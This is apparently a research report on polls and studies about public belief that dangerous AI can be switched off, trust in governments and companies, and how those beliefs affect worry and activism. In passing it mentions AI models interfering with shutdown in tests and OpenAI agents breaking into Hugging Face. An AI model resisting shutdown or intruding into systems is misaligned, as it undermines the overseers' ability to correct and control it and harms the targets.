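Someone who believes that people could always shut down a dangerous AI ought to call that unlikely. If everyone answered consistently, no more than 37% of Americans could hold this belief, and the real figure would be lower because the 37% includes people who weren't sure. That is close to the 35% that Field found among experts, though this may well be a coincidence.

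Not everyone answered consistently. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will "never surpass human intelligence". Since 63% and 61% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both predictions likely. It is hard to see how an AI that never surpasses human intelligence could become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Some people may have agreed with whatever sounded plausible. Others may have taken "control" to mean steering an AI rather than stopping it, and might have said that they could still unplug one they couldn't steer. Either way, the share of Americans who believe AI can be switched off could be higher than 37%.

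More recent polls find a lot of worry about AI but are even less informative about whether people believe it can be switched off. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. People can have this worry and still believe that AI can be switched off. OpenAI's agents acted on their own when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI was still able to shut them down.

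In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. People who mainly fear misuse can easily believe that AI can be switched off, because a terrorist using AI would not switch it off even if they could.

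People who distrust AI companies can likewise be sure that someone could shut down a dangerous AI and still worry about whether the person in charge would do it. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, who have more control than anyone over whether the most powerful models keep running.

### A fall that probably didn't happen

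The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, reportedly found that concern about loss of control had dropped from 67% to 36%. There are good reasons to doubt this finding, but if it is right, faith in human control might have grown a great deal.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) is based on the foundation's main survey, which covered more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. A survey carried out once can't measure a change over time, so the 67% and the 36% would have to come from different surveys, or from different questions or groups within the same one. If they came from the same survey, the difference between them would not be a fall. Two surveys could be meaningfully compared only if their wording, countries and sampling methods matched.

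*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by the foundation's own staff, is also evidence against a rise in public confidence. It reported in November 2025 that concern about loss of control was "holding steady", with around 60% of people concerned in various polls, including the foundation's. This is close to the Yahoo/YouGov figure from October, although people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. Unless the 67% and the 36% are shown to come from comparable questions, there is no reason to think the public has become more confident that AI can be controlled.

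The foundation's survey suggests that people seldom think about the subject. Respondents ranked AI as a less serious problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, although majorities were concerned about its effects on jobs and relationships when asked. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, but 53% of Yahoo/YouGov's respondents thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Opinions that vary this much between surveys are probably not very firm, and opinions about off switches are unlikely to be firmer.

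### The question that pollsters haven't asked

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the national poll that comes closest to measuring the belief that AI can be switched off. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, published the results. Respondents said whether AI already had each of several abilities, would gain it within a certain number of years, or would never have it. One of the abilities was acting to prevent its own shutdown.

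The pollsters treated "already can" as the correct answer, and fewer than half of respondents chose it. Those who answered "never" come closest to holding the switch-off belief. Others who didn't choose "already can" don't necessarily hold it, since some may have expected AI to gain the ability within two or three years, and others weren't sure. Some who answered correctly might also hold the belief, because a person can know that AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests and still expect humans to succeed in switching them off every time.

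Bryson Gillette, which scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI can already do, found a pattern similar to Field's. Among the highest scorers, 77% considered the possibility of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the lowest scorers. This comparison is partly circular, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which are themselves reasons to worry about control.

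Using AI was not associated with caution in the same way. Frequent users, people who worked in technology and self-described experts supported regulation, but their views tended to resemble those of the low scorers. The most worried experts in Field's study were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning than the others. Doubts about control seem to be associated with knowing how AI can misbehave, and much less with using or building it.

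No one appears to have asked a representative sample in any country whether people could always shut down a dangerous AI. YouGov and the British government both survey attitudes to AI regularly, and either could easily add the question. The best guess is that a minority of American adults hold this belief, but many more than the 2% or 3% who mention it unprompted.

A good poll would need more than one question. Pollsters could ask half the sample whether they agree that "people will always be able to shut down an AI that becomes dangerous", and ask the other half about the opposite statement, to detect people who agree with everything. Separate questions about current and future systems would help, because someone who believes today's chatbots can be shut down may not expect the same of later systems. Pollsters could then ask those who do expect it whether they think the company or the government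 would shut the AI down.

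## How many people expect government to manage the risk

About two thirds of Americans have little or no confidence that their government can regulate AI effectively, and about two thirds want it to regulate AI more. People in most other countries also want regulation, but their trust in their own country to provide it varies widely. These findings don't show how many people believe government will stop a dangerous AI, because pollsters hardly ever ask whether it will act in time.

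Polls on the subject measure four opinions: that government should act, that it can act, that it is already doing enough, and that it will act when it has to. Only the last is the government-response belief.

### Wide support for rules

Support for government action is broad, though it shrinks as the question becomes more specific. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A Harris poll for a Harvard research centre found that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 66%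 wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. "More regulation" refers to government action, whereas "guardrails" could mean almost anything, including rules that companies write for themselves.

The question closest to loss of control came from an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

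In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, most Americans wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting AI safety standards. 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

People can want something without thinking it urgent. In October 2026, 21% of Americans chose AI when Navigator Research asked which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025 and level with the shares for crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation.

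### Confidence in Washington

In February 2026, 67% of American adults had "not too much" or no confidence in the government to regulate the use of AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 2026, a year into Trump's second term, the share lacking confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

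Neither party seems naturally more trusting on this subject. Averaged over the two surveys, 64% of Democrats and about 66% of Republicans lacked confidence. Holding the White House made a much bigger difference. On average, about 58% of the president's party lacked confidence, compared with 72% of the other party.

Party loyalty doesn't explain the whole change, because doubt grew both among supporters of the president's party and among supporters of the other party. In the first group, the share lacking confidence rose from 54% (Democrats under Biden) to 61% (Republicans under Trump). In the second, it rose from 70% (Republicans under Biden) to 74% (Democrats under Trump).

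Opinions of AI companies moved in a similar way. The share of all adults with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The 2024 election did not change who runs these companies, so some of the Democrats' loss of confidence in government may come from a wider unease about AI under Trump and have little to do with how well they think officials could regulate it.

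### What government is doing now

Most Americans also think the government has done too little so far to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 American citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% said the government had done too little, 26% said about the right amount, and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little".

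The answers also varied with people's outlook on AI. Among those who expected its effect on the country to be very negative, 83% said government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The second figure is rough because only about 90 respondents were in that group, but it suggests that many enthusiasts would like more regulation.

An answer of "too little" could refer to fake videos or electricity bills as easily as to a catastrophe. A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked registered voters a more pointed question, whether the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks of AI seriously. According to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 57% said the administration was taking them not seriously enough or not seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. A Taiwanese account of the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂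 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), adds that a third of Republicans criticised the administration, and that 62% of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

Those interviews ran from 30 September to 5 October, just after Trump and leading AI executives signed their voluntary safety accord on 29 September. Most voters were evidently still unconvinced that the administration was serious, although a single poll can't show whether the accord changed anyone's mind.

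### Why the American figures differ

Across these polls, the share of Americans who distrust government on AI ranges from a sixth to two thirds, depending on the question.

| What people judged | When (2026) | Critical answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's ability to regulate the use of AI | February | Not too much confidence, or none | 67% |
| Trump's handling of AI | September | Disapprove | 67% |
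| The administration's attitude to AI risks | September–October | Not serious enough, or not at all | 57% |
| Congress's attitude to AI risks | September–October | Not serious enough, or not at all | 54% |
| Which party would handle AI better | September | Can't trust either | 39% |
| Whom they most trust to regulate AI | October | Nobody on the list | 17% |

Much of the variation comes from whom people are judging. Answers about Trump's handling of AI partly reflect opinions of Trump, while "the government" also includes agencies, civil servants and perhaps future presidents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) compared the parties and found that 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job and 21% the Republicans. Someone can prefer one party while expecting little of it, so the 39% who trusted neither probably understates the distrust.

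The answer options matter as much. The 17% comes from Navigator Research, which asked people to pick the three entities they trusted most. Nearly half (48%) picked independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33% picked a new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. People who distrust the present government could pick the experts or the new agency, which has no record yet, instead of "none".

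Pollsters also differ in how they treat lukewarm answers. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a large international study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, asked how much confidence people had in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. In advanced economies, 42% had low confidence, 32% moderate and 26% high. It would be accurate to report either that 58% had at least moderate confidence or that only 26% had high confidence. Many people who chose "not too much confidence" in the February survey of Americans would probably have chosen "moderate" if they could. The two surveys also asked about different tasks, and a government might be good at regulating other people's AI but careless with its own.

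Timing may explain some of the rest. The February survey came before Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The autumn polls came after both events.

### The missing question

None of these pollsters asked Americans whether the government *will* stop a dangerous AI before it does serious harm. The closest question was about confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, since anyone with that confidence presumably expects the government to try. At most 33% of Americans had it in February. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 34% thought the government had done enough or too much. A third is therefore a reasonable first guess at the share of Americans who believe the government will stop a dangerous AI, but the true share could be higher or lower.

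The guess would be too low if many people distrust regulation but still expect the government to stop a dangerous AI. An American who thinks Congress writes bad laws may expect the armed forces to cut the power in an emergency. People who say government has done too little so far may also assume it will catch up once the danger is obvious, roughly as regulators did with the 737 MAX. The guess would be too high if people who have confidence in government were thinking of privacy or faulty hiring software. Some people who say the current amount of regulation is about right may also see no danger to prevent.

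Respondents occasionally say whether they expect the government to manage the risk, even when they aren't asked. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that under Trump "we're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want". She expects the government not to act, which is different from saying that it couldn't.

### Trust abroad

Americans are less likely to trust their government to regulate AI than people in many other countries. In *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025), Poushter, Fagan and Corichi found that a median of 55% of adults across 25 surveyed countries trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively, while 32% did not. Trust was highest in India, where 89% trusted their country and 71% trusted it "a lot". Roughly two thirds or more trusted their country in Australia, Germany, Indonesia, Israel, the Netherlands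 and South Africa, compared with only 22% in Greece.

People in many other countries, like Americans, trust the government more when their own side runs it. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. In 19 countries, people who felt more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it, and in Greece the gap between the excited and the concerned was 35 percentage points. People's answers about AI regulation therefore partly reflect their views of the government and of AI in general.

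Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about the rules already in force for AI. They asked each person about one kind of AI, such as AI in healthcare or generative AI tools. Four statements covered whether regulation was adequate, whether the law helped make this AI safe, whether governance could protect against problems, and whether the safeguards were enough to make the respondent comfortable. Across all countries, 43% agreed that the safeguards were adequate, 38% disagreed and 19% were neutral. Agreement was 55% in emerging economies and 37% in advanced ones.

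In one survey, about two thirds or more of Germans and Australians trust their country to regulate AI, but in the other, only 33% of Germans and 30% of Australians consider the existing safeguards adequate. These answers are consistent if people believe their government could provide adequate safeguards but hasn't yet. In Greece, more people consider the safeguards adequate (35%) than trust the country to regulate AI (22%), perhaps because some credit the European Union for the safeguards.

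Across the 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the average rating of existing safeguards stayed the same, though it slipped in nine of them. In Germany, the share of people who thought the safeguards adequate fell from 41% to 31%. These two figures are based on a slightly narrower set of questions than the 33% figure.

### Satisfaction and the demand for regulation

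People who think the safeguards are adequate may feel less need for regulation. In China, 69% say the safeguards are adequate and 63% say regulation is needed, compared with 30% and 77% in Australia. The table adds eight more countries from the same study.

| Country | Safeguards are adequate | Regulation is needed |
|---|---|---|
| India | 73% | 48% |
| China | 69% | 63% |
| United Arab Emirates | 68% | 57% |
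| Norway | 51% | 71% |
| Spain | 42% | 82% |
| Germany | 33% | 71% |
| United Kingdom | 33% | 80% |
| Australia | 30% | 77% |
| United States | 29% | 72% |
| Finland | 23% | 86% |

Across these ten countries, the correlation between satisfaction with the rules and demand for regulation is −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 would be none. This strong correlation is mostly due to India, China and the United Arab Emirates. Among the other seven countries it is only −0.40, which could easily be chance with so few countries. Norwegians are much more satisfied than Germans but equally keen on regulation. Spaniards are more satisfied than Britons, Australians or Americans, yet demand for regulation is higher in Spain. The table mainly shows a difference between three emerging economies, where most people are content with the rules, and seven advanced ones, where demand for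 regulation is above 70% whether or not people are content.

Even the stronger correlation would be weak evidence about individuals, because it compares national averages. Within India, the people who think the safeguards are adequate might be the ones who most want regulation. The correlation also could not show that satisfaction reduces demand for regulation. People in emerging economies are more optimistic about AI, which could make them both happier with the current rules and less eager for new ones. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their data.

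The wording is also ambiguous. The statement was that regulation "is needed", without "more", so people could agree because they thought their country had good rules and should keep them. Since 69% and 63% add up to 132%, at least 32% of the Chinese respondents must have said both that the safeguards were adequate and that regulation was needed. In India and the Emirates, by contrast, most people said there was already too much regulation of AI, so those who called the safeguards adequate may often have meant that they wanted no more.

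A tendency in some countries to agree with any survey statement can't explain why one figure is low where the other is high, because it would raise both. Reluctance to criticise the authorities is harder to rule out in China and the United Arab Emirates. The online samples in emerging economies also overrepresented educated people, but the differences between countries remained when the researchers adjusted for age and education.

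### Rules that few people have heard of

Most people who judge these safeguards know little about them. Across the 47 countries, 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI where they lived. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Among advanced economies, awareness was highest in Norway, at 32%, and below 17% in most of the others, including the United States.

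If 43% of people think the safeguards are adequate and only 17% have heard of any, then at least 26% think they are adequate without having heard of any. That is at least three fifths of those who think the safeguards are adequate. The same calculation for the United States gives at least 12% of the population, out of the 29% who think the safeguards are adequate. Some of these people may assume, often correctly, that general laws on safety or fraud apply to AI. Others probably assume that somebody must be taking care of it.

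Not knowing about AI rules can also make people dissatisfied. Large majorities in Britain and the United States had not heard of any, and most people there did not call the safeguards adequate. The EU had passed its AI Act before the researchers collected their data, but the first obligations did not yet apply. People in the EU were still no more aware of AI rules than people in other advanced economies, and no more satisfied with them.

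This means that people's confidence that government will manage AI's risks usually rests on their general feeling about government, and seldom on knowledge of the law. News about a particular law may therefore do little to change that confidence, at least while few people have heard of any AI law.

### A power to stop harmful AI

British pollsters have asked most directly about stopping a dangerous AI, but they asked whether government should be able to do it, not whether people expect it to. Two research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 88% thought it important that government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public. More than 75% wanted government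 or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports similar results from a second poll, of 1,928 adults in late 2025. In that poll, 89% supported a power to halt the use and distribution of AI tools found to cause harm, and 85% supported a power to remove such tools from public access. The institute behind the poll campaigns for stronger regulation, and these questions are easy to agree with because both describe a product that somebody has already judged harmful. But 89% also agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down.

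Neither poll seems to have included a question on whether people thought British regulators already had such a power. Many may have assumed so, since few people anywhere know the rules. They would have been wrong if they had in mind the kind of general power that ministers declined to create in September 2026.

In the late-2025 poll, 84% were concerned that the government would favour technology companies over ordinary people when it regulates AI. This concern is about whether the government would be willing to use its powers, so the question comes closer than any from American pollsters to measuring whether people expect government to manage the risk. But a person can have this concern and still expect the government to act once lives are at stake, so the figure doesn't show how many Britons are counting on it to do so.

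## Whether the beliefs lower concern and support for safety policy

There is little direct evidence that people who expect someone to stop a dangerous AI worry less about it, although the link seems obvious. People with more faith in government's power over AI may even be keener on regulating it.

The beliefs could affect how much people worry, which policies they support, and whether they act on their concern, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*mobilisation*). Someone who is sure that Congress will deal with AI might fear AI and favour every safety bill, yet never write to a senator because it seems unnecessary. That person's answers to a poll about worry would not look unusual.

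### Trusting whoever is in charge

Most people can't check whether a pesticide or a nuclear plant is safe, so they judge the people who manage it instead. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 American students about the risks and benefits of various hazards, how much they knew about each, and how far they trusted the authorities in charge. Greater trust correlated strongly with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit for hazards the students knew little about, but the correlations were not significant for hazards they knew well.

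According to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, people who choose to take a risk mainly need confidence in their own skill and judgement, but when an employer or regulator controls their exposure, trust makes that dependence tolerable. Other people control the public's exposure to AI, since a member of the public can't shut down a frontier model.

AI is also a hazard that most people know little about, so how dangerous it seems to them should depend heavily on how much they trust the people in charge of it. In September 2026, 45% of Americans said in a Quinnipiac University poll that they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Most Americans also lack confidence in the government to regulate AI. If Siegrist and Cvetkovich are right, a minority of Americans feel safer because of who is in charge, and most feel less safe. More people may feel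 reassured in a country like India, where most people trust their own country to regulate AI.

Some later research suggests that people who know little about a hazard care more about whether its managers mean well than whether they are competent. If so, proof that a company is willing to shut down a dangerous AI would reassure these people more than proof that its off switch works.

These findings are correlations, and some of the causation may run the other way. A student who thinks a technology is dangerous might conclude that the authorities in charge of it are doing a poor job.

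### Leaving it to the government

Feeling ignorant may also make people trust the government more. Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay tested this in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), a series of five studies with 511 American and Canadian adults. In one study, 58 Canadians read either a simple or a complicated description of the economy. Those who read the complicated one felt more helpless, depended on the government more, trusted it more to manage the economy, and were less keen to learn about the subject. In another, people who felt they knew little about oil supplies became more reluctant to learn about them when a shortage seemed imminent.

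Shepherd and Kay propose that people who can't understand a problem feel dependent on the government to solve it, so they want to believe that it is coping and avoid information that might show otherwise. If this applies to AI, it would explain how someone could keep expecting the government to step in without finding out whether it has the power to. It would also mean that campaigners who stress how complicated and urgent the problem is could make some people less willing to hear about it.

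This may not describe most Americans. A study of 58 people can easily produce a chance result, and governments have managed economies and energy supplies for much longer than they have dealt with AI. Most Americans know very little about AI regulation, but they don't trust the government to get it right. A feeling of ignorance also wouldn't explain why their confidence depends on which party holds the White House.

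### The seizure on the intercom

John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) is about action rather than worry. Students in New York each sat alone in a room and discussed college life over an intercom. Then one of the other voices, a recording, sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

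Darley and Latané called this *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could. The students who did nothing seemed, if anything, more upset than those who went for help, and many had trembling hands and sweating palms. By analogy, voters might be very worried about AI and still leave action to engineers, politicians and campaigners, so a poll showing widespread concern doesn't rule out diffusion of responsibility.

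Diffusion of responsibility does not always leave the victim worse off. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of helping, and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is about 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. One person is enough to report a seizure. But a petition needs thousands of signatures, so it fails if each citizen becomes less likely to sign because there are so many others.

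### When confidence makes people do more

Some kinds of confidence should make people more willing to support a policy. One is *response efficacy*, the belief that a proposed measure would work against a danger. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte argued that frightened people try to remove a danger if they think they have an effective way to do so. Otherwise, they try to get rid of the fear, for example by denying that the danger is real.

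Response efficacy is easy to confuse with the government-response belief because both involve thinking that the government can deal with a dangerous AI. However, someone who thinks a shutdown law would work has a reason to demand one, while someone who thinks the government will step in regardless has a reason not to bother. A pollster who asks only whether the government can regulate AI effectively will count both as confident.

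Some of the best evidence on response efficacy and AI comes from an Oxford master's dissertation. Its author, Johanna, posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article focused on the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

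The frightening article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one raised it the least. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article would have had a larger effect if readers had found it as credible as the others.

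Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Participants said whether they wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support, and the hopeful one had the highest average, though the differences among the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and Johanna thinks this partly explains their support. Fear also increased support. The hopeful article produced at least as much support for regulation as the frightening one, with less worry.

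The results were different for a six-month pause in some AI development. The frightening article increased support for a pause the most, and participants who felt more hopeful were less likely to want one. People who think regulators can manage the danger may see less need to stop. If so, confidence might increase support for moderate rules and reduce support for drastic ones, and a study that asked about only one kind of policy would give a misleading answer.

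The hopeful and frightening articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. People often don't do what they say they will, so this is weak evidence that they would act.

Johanna tested many things without firm hypotheses, and so advises caution about all these results. The experiment also used only one article of each type, so something other than an article's emotional tone could explain its effect, as one reader of the summary pointed out. Nor did it assign people to believe that regulation would work, so participants who liked regulation for other reasons may have been more willing to call it effective.

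### Trust in companies and trust in government

A survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 comes closest to measuring both beliefs alongside support for policy. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used it to compare people with different levels of trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. To measure trust in companies, they asked whether people trusted AI companies in general, whether they trusted the creators of large language models to put safety before profit, and whether they trusted the creators of an AI to control "all current and future versions" of it. This last form of trust is very close to the switch-off belief.

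The researchers measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation. They also measured support for stronger policies, which were bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centres big enough to train it, and on developing sentient AI.

For each kind of trust, the table shows the difference associated with having one standard deviation more of it, among people who are alike in the other two kinds and in characteristics such as age, income and politics. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, and the differences are also in standard deviations. The columns headed "at equal worry" compare people who also see the same amount of risk in AI.

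| More trust in | Perceived risk | Support for slowing AI | The same, at equal worry | Support for bans | The same, at equal worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.14 | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| AI technologies | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |

The paper does not report the figures for perceived risk, but they can be calculated from the others. Controlling for worry changes each figure for policy support by the link between that kind of trust and worry, multiplied by the link between worry and support. For company trust and slowing AI, the change is −0.13 and the link between worry and support is 0.49, so the link between company trust and worry is −0.13 divided by 0.49, or −0.27. The figures for bans, where the link between worry and support is 0.59, give the same result.

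People who trusted AI companies more saw less risk in AI and were less supportive of slowing it down. Among people equally worried about AI, the difference in support for slowing it down is about half as large, and the difference in support for bans disappears (the remaining +0.05 could easily be chance). We would expect this if trust in companies reduced support for regulation mainly by reducing worry. But worry about AI could also lower people's trust in the companies, which would produce much the same survey results.

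Among people with equal trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted the government more were more supportive of both sorts of policy and slightly more worried. But people who trust the government on AI tend to trust companies and AI as well, and that trust cancelled out the difference. Without adjusting for it, people who trusted the government more were about as supportive as others of slowing AI (a correlation of −0.05) and of bans (−0.01), and slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.12 with perceived risk).

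Even the positive figures seem to reflect a belief in the government's power more than trust in it. Two of the three questions that Bullock and colleagues used to measure trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. When they used only the question about trust, the figures for slowing AI and for bans both fell to +0.09. People who think governments could regulate AI are more likely to want them to, as response efficacy would predict. None of the questions was about whether governments *would* use their power, so the survey can't show whether expecting them to makes people complacent.

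Worry was a better predictor of support than any kind of trust. Demographics and exposure to AI explained 6% to 8% of the variation in policy support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. If either belief reduces worry, it could therefore affect support considerably. Bullock and colleagues stress that their data can't establish causes. They also collected the data three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

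### What the beliefs could still be blocking

By September 2026 most Americans were worried about AI and wanted it regulated. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, only 25% were unconcerned about AI as a threat to human survival, and only 9% opposed independent safety standards for AI companies. If the beliefs keep people from worrying or from wanting rules, they affect relatively few people.

People can also want rules without being worried. Since 86% of Americans supported the standards and only 73% were concerned, at least 13% must have supported them without saying they were concerned. That is about half of those who didn't express concern. Someone who is relaxed about extinction may still want safety standards because of fraud, faulty medical advice or simple prudence. So even if the switch-off belief makes people calmer, it may reduce support for safety standards only a little.

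The beliefs could have a larger effect on support for costly policies. In a Quinnipiac University poll on what American companies should do about the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. A person who thinks a dangerous AI can always be shut down might reasonably prefer slowing down to stopping. The beliefs could also help explain why most Americans don't name AI as a priority for the president and Congress, since people who expect someone else to handle a problem have less reason to call it urgent.

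The shortfall is greatest in action. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, calls the distance between concern and participation a "mobilization gap" in a Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*. PauseAI, which campaigns against the extinction risk from AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Both examples come from *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur who wants campaigners to talk about more immediate harms. The comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI, since signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest.

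Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, which surveyed 2,911 adults in Britain, found that people who favour regulating AI were more likely than others to vote and to be politically active. General political passivity therefore does not explain why they do so little about AI.

### Other explanations for inaction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people fail to mobilise because they minimise or reject reminders of their own death. A warning that AI could kill everyone is such a reminder, so its boldness may attract attention and then lead people to dismiss it. They do not refer to off switches or trust in government in this explanation.

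They also blame *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated doubling. Suppose an AI's ability on some measure doubles every six months. After five years it will be 1,024 times its starting level, but someone who assumes that every six months will add as much as the first will expect it to be only 11 times as high. The third obstacle they describe is that people find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, such as an AI takeover.

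These explanations are compatible with the switch-off belief, and could even explain why people hold it. Someone who wants to stop thinking about extinction can use "you can just turn it off" as a convenient reason to dismiss it. Someone who underestimates how fast AI will improve may assume that future systems will be as easy to shut down as today's. In either case, people who believed in the off switch would be less worried than others, but changing their minds about it might not make them worry more, because they might find another reason to be calm.

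Mortality avoidance can't explain everything, because most Americans tell pollsters that they are concerned about human survival. Messages about extinction also cause worry, and the frightening article in the Oxford experiment caused a good deal of it. In experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, described in the entrepreneur's essay, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. These messages seem less effective at getting people to act.

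Trippenbach and colleagues tested this with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Fifteen times, each respondent saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

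This method, called *maximum difference scaling*, is good at ranking messages because respondents can't approve of them all. But it doesn't measure how many people would act. It would produce a ranking even if every respondent would sign a petition on any of the themes, or if none would sign anything. The researchers' focus groups also give a reason for caution about the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

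A British trial did measure an action, signing a real petition for AI regulation. Social Change Lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, who read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, it was randomised and preregistered. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the highest-scoring harm, in which case the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed the petition.

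Extinction was a weak theme for mobilisation in both the American and British results. Jobs were the top theme in the United States but came well behind the environment in Britain. The American test had no messages about the environment, so this contrast may reflect the choice of themes more than any difference between the countries.

In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act over harms that were already happening and over harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. The essay uses these findings to explain the opposition to data centres, which includes more than 800 community groups in 49 American states. Their members can see who is building the data centre, and their local officials can refuse permission.

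Confidence in others might partly explain why distant harms cause so little anger. When a harm is years away, someone still has time to prevent it, and there is nobody to be angry with until they fail. Someone who expects a company to shut down a dangerous AI has no reason to be angry with it before a shutdown is needed. But people might also not get angry about extinction because it seems unreal to them, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue. Both explanations imply that the same messages will work, so testing more messages can't show which one is right.

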